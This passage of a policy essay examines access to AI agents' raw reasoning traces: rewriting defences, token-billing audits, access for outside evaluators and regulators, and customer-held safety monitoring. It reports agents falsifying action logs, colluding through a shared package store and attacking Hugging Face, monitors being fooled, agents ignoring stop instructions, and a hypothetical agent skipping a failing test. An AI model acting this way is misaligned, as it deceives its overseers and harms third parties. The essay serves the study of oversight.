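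On grade-school mathematics problems, rewriting the traces cut a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%, close to the 5.2% it reached when trained on final answers alone. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. With a rewriter the same size as the teacher, the student's accuracy still fell to 30.2%, and the teacher's stayed at about 88%. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces did not help the student. Ma and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning would help, though Javaheri and colleagues used it to undo the milder forms of antidistillation sampling.

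A trace altered by antidistillation sampling still gives a deployer limited evidence of what the agent did, because the teacher wrote those tokens and used them as its working memory. But the reader can't tell whether a strange remark reflects the model's reasoning or only the defence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes to alter only a few influential parts of a trace and to make the changes hard to detect. Such a trace would be easier to read but worse as evidence, since the altered passages could be the ones an investigator cares about.

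A rewritten trace is closer to an account by someone else. Correcting the teacher's mistakes is welcome in a mathematics tutor, but it could hide the mistake that an engineer investigating the payroll agent is looking for. The rewriter might remove the remark about the rounding test or rephrase it as "deferring a residual nonconformity". Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to plant watermarks, which are arbitrary statements such as "x137 = 666" that the agent never thought but that a provider could later look for in a suspected copy. An altered trace may still explain an answer well enough, but nobody should use it to decide whether an agent cheated unless they can compare it with the original.

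### Checking the bill for hidden tokens

Providers charge for hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's and Google's documentation on this and gives an example in which a single request used 2,624 reasoning tokens. The customer receives that number but can't check it by counting the tokens, because the text is hidden.

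*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could overcharge for hidden reasoning by reporting too many tokens or by making the model write more than the task needs. Showing customers the raw trace would expose false reporting, because they could count the tokens themselves, but it would not settle whether a long-winded trace was padded.

Several projects try to verify the number of reasoning tokens without revealing the text. *Predictive Auditing* estimates how long the reasoning should have been, which might reveal a gross overcharge but not a modest one. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider commit cryptographically to the hidden tokens, so that it cannot change them later, and then checks whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. *Token Inflation* (2026) defeated this check by reusing or inventing plausible reasoning, and inflated counts by 1,469% on average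 without detection. Such audits are vulnerable because they rely on evidence supplied by the company being audited.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the billing errors that can arise when an agent makes many calls through an intermediary. The final bill may count a call twice, omit it or charge it to the wrong task. The paper's system, TokenProv, matches each charge to an authenticated receipt from the provider. This would help the payroll company check which calls it is paying for, but a genuine receipt could presumably still contain an inflated token count.

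Some indirect evidence suggests that providers' token counts are about right. Panfilov and colleagues found that the lengths of the traces they reconstructed usually matched the billed token counts. But they assumed that the bills were accurate and, for some models, used the reported count to choose the best reconstruction, so this was not an independent audit. Customers currently have no reliable way to verify the count. These studies show that a provider could overcharge, but they don't show that any provider has.

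### Whether raw traces would mislead their readers

The main reply to the deployer's claim is that many people would understand an agent less well after reading its raw trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that participants found long traces repetitive and overwhelming, and lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself. In *ReTrace* (2025), people described a model's strategy better when they used an interactive visualization than when they read the raw text. The median score on a three-point scale was 1.5 with the visualization and 1.0 with the raw text. Some traces are also barely English, such as the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, which was full of phrases like "Need need comply".

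A wrong trace can be worse when it is clear than when it is confusing. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess another model's analyses of possible security holes in code. In one case, the model claimed that a hidden null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim sounds plausible but is wrong, because the functions that copy the text stop at the same character as the one that measures it. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, even though it had the code and the reference answer, while two human reviewers rejected it. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

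Extra text can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) had an AI monitor check whether a model's answers followed a set of written principles. In some cases, the monitor spotted a violation from the answer alone but changed its verdict when it also saw the model's reasoning, which justified the violation. This became more common as training went on. Both results concern AI monitors, but a busy engineer could presumably make the same mistake.

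Like the other arguments about user experience, these findings give little reason to keep the raw trace from a deployer that asks for it. The payroll company employs people who can check a suspicious passage against the code, and it could give them something like ReTrace's visualization, which needs the full trace. A monitor can judge the answer before it sees the reasoning, then flag any case in which seeing the reasoning changes its judgment. Summaries can mislead too, and their readers have less to check them against. For most tasks, the engineer could read the summary and open the raw trace only when something in the action log, such as a new skip marker, needs explaining. The engineer's explanation would help an employee with a wrong payslip more than either text would.

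## The case for access by outside evaluators and regulators

The payroll company can use a raw trace to judge one piece of work, but it can't learn from that trace how often the model skips failing tests, how many of those cases the developer's monitor catches, or whether training has taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. These are questions about the developer, and the public mostly has to rely on the developer's own answers.

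In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now says it scrutinizes its agents' traces much more closely. An outsider who cannot read the traces cannot check OpenAI's claim about the monitoring system or tell how well the closer scrutiny works.

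### What outsiders cannot check without traces

Suppose a developer sets up 100 cases in which an agent skips a failing test. The developer reports that its monitor catches 60 of them from the agent's actions alone, and 90 when it can also read the traces. An outside laboratory with ordinary customer access could try to reproduce the first figure but not the second, because it would have only summaries of the traces. If it got a lower score, it could not tell whether the summaries were poor or the developer had exaggerated. With raw traces, the laboratory could repeat the whole experiment with its own monitor. It could also examine the ten cases the developer's monitor missed to see whether the traces didn't mention skipping the test or the monitor overlooked a plain statement of it.

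Evaluators also need traces to judge whether a good test result predicts behavior outside the test, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes reading the chain of thought as a primary way to detect this awareness, because models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test environment. It expects more capable models to conceal their awareness better, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model was unaware. Evaluators can currently read traces only if the developer agrees.

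One recent case shows what an outside reader can add, although it concerned a written report rather than an AI agent's reasoning trace. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said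 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but METR could tell how close the estimate was to two only because it had read the private version.

### Five conditions and five indicators

Davies and Bearman propose a short list of things developers should disclose about their models' traces. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, in which a failure at one point undermines everything after it. They chose an indicator for each condition from 21 candidates, then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three got the same marks.

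| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning | Third-party access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the trace | Naturalness | An average legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
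| The trace reflects the model's actual computation | Faithfulness | Scores on a set of tests | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| The trace tells a monitor more than actions do | Uplift | The monitor's results with actions only, traces only, and everything | Full |

Evaluators need several tests of faithfulness because a reasoning trace can mislead in several ways. They can give the model a hint and check whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. They can alter the trace, which should make the answer worse if the model was relying on it. They can also reword the trace without changing its meaning. If performance then drops, the exact wording may have carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

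Davies and Bearman put third-party access first because outsiders cannot reproduce the other four results without the traces. Access also gives early warning if a developer switches to a design that reasons without writing anything down, because outside readers would notice that the traces had disappeared.

A model might go unnoticed if it kept writing reasoning traces it no longer needed, so Davies and Bearman added architecture to the first indicator. They cite media reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Such a model could write a sensible trace while doing more of its reasoning outside it.

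Davies and Bearman would give access to evaluators embedded in the developer, independent verification organizations, governments and accredited researchers. They would exclude the general public because of the risks of distillation and dangerous content. Approved readers would get the raw text through an API, on clearly stated terms.

Davies and Bearman's audit only partly supports their conclusion that the full set of disclosures is feasible. They base it on at least one company having reported something on every indicator, but only uplift earned a full mark, so nobody has yet shown that full disclosure of the other four is practical. The companies also define and test these properties differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Davies and Bearman worked from public documents and want someone with deeper access to repeat the audit.

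The framework also does not cover whether developers train models to produce traces that look good, although the safety case for keeping traces secret depends on developers not doing this. Davies and Bearman mostly avoid indicators of training pressure because outsiders often can't verify them and developers consider the details highly sensitive.

### What outsiders have read so far

Of the outside groups whose access terms are public, METR has had the most extensive access to traces. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and told it how they monitored agents. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly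 could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. A company could still withdraw without any public notice until it had approved the release of its information. It could also redact anything non-public, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

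With this access, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It also found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but could be disabled or fooled. METR (2026) said in a June progress report that it had seen information about the models' architecture and measured their performance on four benchmarks without reasoning. But METR, though better placed than other outside readers, had to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they had intentionally trained the traces to look legible.

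#### Reading the traces after the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face break-in led to a different kind of access, in which outsiders read traces to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents stuck on the impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automated scorer worked.

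Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings.

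The reasoning traces were especially valuable because agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries of this kind, all of them small experiments. In their traces, agents discussed tampering openly ("We can modify transcript!") and recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. An investigator with only the action logs would have had less reason to distrust those logs and much less evidence of the agents' intent.

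METR has its own list of what a thorough investigation needs, which The Decoder summarizes. The investigators at OpenAI got part of it.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
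| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The main model, an internal prototype, accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, so its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves.

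OpenAI let the public read much less. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from raw traces, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. A hundred short excerpts would be of little use for distillation, though their wording might reveal something about how OpenAI trained the model.

The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators therefore could not test OpenAI's statement that its trace monitor would probably have caught the attack, even though they had the traces on which the monitor could be run.

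METR also had far more text than three people could read, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One of these agents described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project, but its description did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. Outside readers therefore need computing power and time as well as permission, and preferably an independent model to help them.

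#### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic offer

Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's statement that it may share raw traces to help evaluators "bound latent capabilities", which means estimating the most a model could do beyond what it has shown. The access must be proportionate to a specific purpose, and Google would presumably decide whether it is.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*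 (2026), adds that they can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, which presumably gives them access to raw traces. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but it can require METR to cut certain categories of material.

Redactions can be large. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened. It described the important gaps and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can learn which interpretation METR preferred, but cannot judge whether it was right.

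### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model on the market and to its chains of thought, where these exist. Evaluators should also be able to study the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer publishes criteria for choosing evaluators and may require them to work on its premises or hardware. It need not give this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

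The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The EU's AI Act, which underlies the Code, is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means. That wording seems broad enough to include raw traces, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

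The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the Code's access rule. The rule covers only versions on the market, so evaluators might have gotten the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol under it, but not those of the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, explain how they use outside assessors, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It does not require any developer to give anyone raw traces. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers. California could therefore punish a developer for some false claims about its monitoring, but the law gives the state no routine way to discover them.

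The main American initiative of 2026 is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, from internal reviews to outside auditors and evaluators (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The accord creates no binding rules, and Basu (2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

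*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability gains must not come at the expense of scrutiny. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cites several other incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. An action log could show that an agent sent such a tip, but an investigator deciding who was responsible would also want to know whether the agent believed the tip, whether someone had planted the idea, and whether earlier traces contained warning signs for the developer. The developer holds that evidence and may be at fault, which is a good reason to let a court or regulator demand it.

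### Leaks, architecture secrets and goodwill

METR (2026) published evidence of its own risk of leaks, describing two security near-misses. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key to public AI models from a researcher's personal server, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May METR accidentally left a database of unpublished evaluation data open to anyone who could exploit a bug. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it included some sensitive model data, a category that covers hidden reasoning. Attackers probed the faulty service, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug, which an independent researcher reported.

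The incidents are a strong argument against sending large collections of raw traces to every qualified organization, but a weaker one against letting evaluators read traces at the developer's offices or on its equipment, as in the Hugging Face investigation and Anthropic's current arrangement. The developer can then use the same protections it applies to its own staff. Evaluators lose some independence because they rely on the developer's machines and permissions, and the arrangement would be inconvenient for accredited researchers elsewhere. These drawbacks seem acceptable for the most sensitive traces.

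Architecture is harder to share safely because an evaluator could simply remember the important idea. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's warning that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks", although Anthropic said it would generally try to share details that were highly relevant to a risk assessment. METR's pilot suggests a workable compromise in which a few evaluators see the relevant details and publish only whether the model can carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Even without those details, evaluators can get some evidence by testing the model with reasoning turned off. But they would have to repeat the check for each new architecture, and a reassuring result for the models of early 2026 is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

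A developer can also choose which traces an evaluator sees. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the main message board. To check that set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

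That check worked because METR could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. For everyday monitoring, an evaluator could request the traces for a random sample of the developer's usage records, so the developer could not choose only reassuring traces. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the usage records were complete.

Evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill may be the most serious weakness of current arrangements. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of its pilot and its judgement about which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting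 outsiders in again. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, but it had reason to be cautious, since the companies could decline to take part next time.

Funding creates a similar problem for other evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR avoids payment from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits on the Hugging Face investigation.

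A legal duty to allow inspections would make evaluators less dependent on developers' permission. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, urges Congress to require assessments like METR's pilot and compares them to inspections of nuclear facilities. If developers could not refuse future inspections, evaluators would have less reason to soften their findings. The law would also have to prevent developers from choosing the questions and deleting most of the evidence from the report. It could let developers keep real secrets from the public while requiring them to show the full report to a regulator.

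A duty to grant access would not provide people qualified to use it, however. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A regulator without staff who can interpret a strange trace, or the computing power to search millions of traces, would have to rely on the developer's explanation.

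The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation came from OpenAI's own tests. Evaluators would learn more about how well monitors work in ordinary use from random samples of customers' sessions, but those samples could include the payroll company's trace, with its password and details of its software. The company may reasonably expect a say in whether an outside evaluator reads that trace.

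## The case for customers keeping custody of their own records

The payroll company may not want the AI developer's staff to read its records either. Until 2026, business customers with this concern could often get zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no records that its staff could read later.

Zero data retention has always had exceptions. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI still keeps suspect images for its staff to review, according to a footnote in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic keeps the results of the classifiers that screen requests for misuse, and may store the text itself to comply with the law or combat misuse. Both companies also decide which customers qualify.

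In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said they were missing serious misuse because they checked requests one at a time. Anthropic's first solution was to store customers' conversations for 30 days. After customers objected, it moved to a design much like OpenAI's, in which the customer can keep the records and the developer's automated systems read them, but its employees do not.

### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

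In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers ask both questions every day, so no one has much reason to suspect an attack without seeing the two together.

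Other attacks depend on repetition, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A classifier with no record of earlier attempts can't detect this repetition. Stolen access keys are also hard to spot, since a thief's requests may look ordinary until someone compares them with the account's usual activity. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

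An agent can also go wrong gradually without anyone meaning harm. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. A monitor that no longer had a record of that instruction would detect nothing unusual in the agent's next step.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record. It could store only a label for each request, such as "asked about a software flaw", but thousands of innocent engineers would get the same labels as Houze's attacker. The full text makes them easier to tell apart. So somebody has to keep the text for a while, but it doesn't have to be the developer, and the developer's staff don't have to read it.

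### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Anthropic's data retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, for these models and any later ones with similar abilities. Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older models, but had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

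The change was especially awkward for customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers. Some had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS, but to use Fable 5 they had to agree to share data with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, quotes AWS's warning that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". AWS later dropped this condition. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the records, and AWS staff do any human review that Anthropic requires.

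Some customers refused to accept the rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 rather than expose those questions. Banks, hospitals and law firms had legal reasons to hold back, since many operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information. Letting Anthropic store their data also meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts.

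In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read the requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was among the early testers, and the Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was trying to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

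Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. The design work had started before OpenAI's move, though the timing suggests that competition may well have hastened the announcement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic had spent months on the design with eight members of a financial-industry security group, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi.

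### Where the records go

All three arrangements depend on software that reads many requests together. They differ in who stores the text and who learns about a problem.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where records sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on services such as Bedrock | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
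| Who holds the encryption keys | The company storing the records, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What the monitor reads | Prompts and outputs kept for 30 days | Related interactions, over an unstated period | A rolling window of traffic, of unstated length |
| What signal leaves | A flag that can open the conversation to human review | Category and severity to OpenAI; a full alert to the customer | A "Safety Case" for the customer, with no prompts or responses in it |
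| Who reviews a flag | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer; OpenAI decides whether to act on the signal | The customer |
| Known exceptions | Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, or longer if the law requires | OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for review | On Bedrock, AWS may keep and review suspected child abuse images |

Suppose a thief steals the payroll company's access key. On Monday the thief asks the model about a flaw in a hospital's software, and on Thursday asks how to stay unnoticed on the hospital's network.

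Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have both conversations on file. If its software connected them and raised a flag, an approved reviewer could open them, and a log that the reviewer cannot alter would record the access. The reviewer would find out what the thief was doing, but might also see payroll data if the flagged material contained any. Without a flag, Anthropic's staff could not normally read the conversations. Customers were therefore objecting to something that would happen fairly rarely, but a bank whose rules forbid outsiders to see a document cannot allow it even once.

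With Private Safety Processing, the conversations would be stored on the payroll company's infrastructure. OpenAI's software would read them together and send OpenAI a signal amounting to "cyberattack, high severity". OpenAI could suspend the account without knowing what the thief had typed. The payroll company would get the full alert, look up the two conversations and probably realize that no employee had written them. It could then choose to show them to OpenAI to get its access back.

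With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the software would produce a Safety Case. The payroll company's security team could collect it from the company's cloud storage or see it alongside alerts from its other security systems. The team could then look up the conversations and cancel the stolen key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials among the things the monitor looks for, along with attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and needs people to handle the alerts.

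Sometimes a company other than the model's developer runs the monitor. If the payroll company buys Claude through Bedrock or Google's equivalent service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment, according to Pogorelec. This would keep the payroll company's secrets further from Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic would depend on the cloud provider to run the safeguards properly.

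These systems look for serious misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions in dangerous ways, such as breaking into a database. None of them seems intended to catch the skipped rounding test. An agent that weakens a test to finish its work would probably not trigger an alert, so the payroll company would still need its own monitor for shoddy work.

### The state of the two rollouts

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 24 November 2026. Customers can use it directly from Anthropic or through AWS and Google Cloud, and Microsoft's service is due to follow. The default for the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is still at least 30 days' retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organizations can get temporary zero data retention for Fable 5.2,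 but only for their own internal business applications.

The temporary offer for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock ends on 31 December. After that, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, with plans to let customers in the programme use their own storage and keys. Smaller customers may see no change, because the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

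OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether it has done either. Retention also depends on how a customer reaches the model. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days unless the customer qualifies for full zero data retention.

### Whether the records include the raw trace

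A customer that keeps its own records may still lack a readable account of its agent's reasoning. Anthropic's policies refer to prompts and completions, and OpenAI's announcement refers to prompts and model responses. Neither company mentions reasoning traces in these documents, so it is unclear whether the monitor reads them or the customer's storage contains them.

The most natural reading is that a stored response includes everything the developer sends back. In sample code for Fable 5.1, AWS tells programmers that a response may contain a thinking block before the answer. But both companies' customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form. So if the payroll company stored a complete record, it could open the file with its own key, but only the developer could decrypt the reasoning inside.

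To read the remark about the rounding test, the company would still have to ask the developer. The developer's staff might then see the trace, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

It also matters whether the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. The developer's software could decrypt the reasoning while checking the records. A monitor limited to prompts and answers might detect that an agent had connected to an outside server but miss the sentence in its reasoning explaining that it meant to break in. On Bedrock, AWS's monitor would need either Anthropic's key or a readable copy of the reasoning.

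One compromise would be to lock the trace so that opening it takes both the customer's key and the developer's. The developer alone could not read the customer's secrets, and the customer could not quietly sell the trace to a competitor. After an incident, they could open it together, perhaps in front of an investigator. Neither company has announced anything like this.

### How software can read what staff cannot

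Encryption protects a stored file, but a monitor has to decrypt the file to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. OpenAI and Anthropic make only the first promise, which is weaker.

The simplest way to keep employees from reading a customer's records is to run the monitor on ordinary servers and deny employees permission to look. This works as long as the company sets the permissions correctly and nobody changes them. A customer has to trust the company on both counts.

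Confidential computing offers stronger protection. The processor sets aside a sealed area for a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the person who administers the machine cannot read what is inside. Remote attestation lets a customer check from a distance which program is running there. For a safety monitor, the two could work together like this:

1. The monitor starts inside the sealed area.
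2. The processor calculates a hash of the monitor's code, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key into the sealed area. The monitor reads the records there and lets out only a category and a severity.

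If someone at the developer added a line of code that copied every prompt to an internal database, the hash would change and the customer's server would refuse to send the key.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program works well. A version that leaked text through a badly designed alert would pass the check if the customer had approved it. So someone the customer trusts must read the code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. Updates make this harder, because every new version has a new hash. A developer that discovers a new kind of attack will want to change its monitor within hours, while a bank may take weeks to approve new software. If the bank accepts updates automatically, the check loses most of its value.

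OpenAI is clearly interested in these methods. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, describes in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* how they could support safeguards without routine human access, and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties. But the summary of the talk does not mention Private Safety Processing, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentions confidential computing or attestation, so customers should not assume that either product uses them. Gogia considers the general approach entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it, a problem that attestation would partly solve.

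### When the flag goes to the misuser

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. The payroll company wants to know about a stolen key, can tell a thief's session from an engineer's, and can cancel the key immediately. Alerts work nearly as well when the culprit is a dishonest employee, provided that employee does not run the security team.

Customers have mixed motives when their own agent causes harm. If the payroll agent broke into a supplier's server, the company would want to stop it but might also be tempted to hide the break-in to avoid a lawsuit. With customer custody, the company would hold the records, the keys and the alert. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have had its own copy of the evidence, though its staff might have been tempted to protect their model's reputation, a temptation that customer custody removes.

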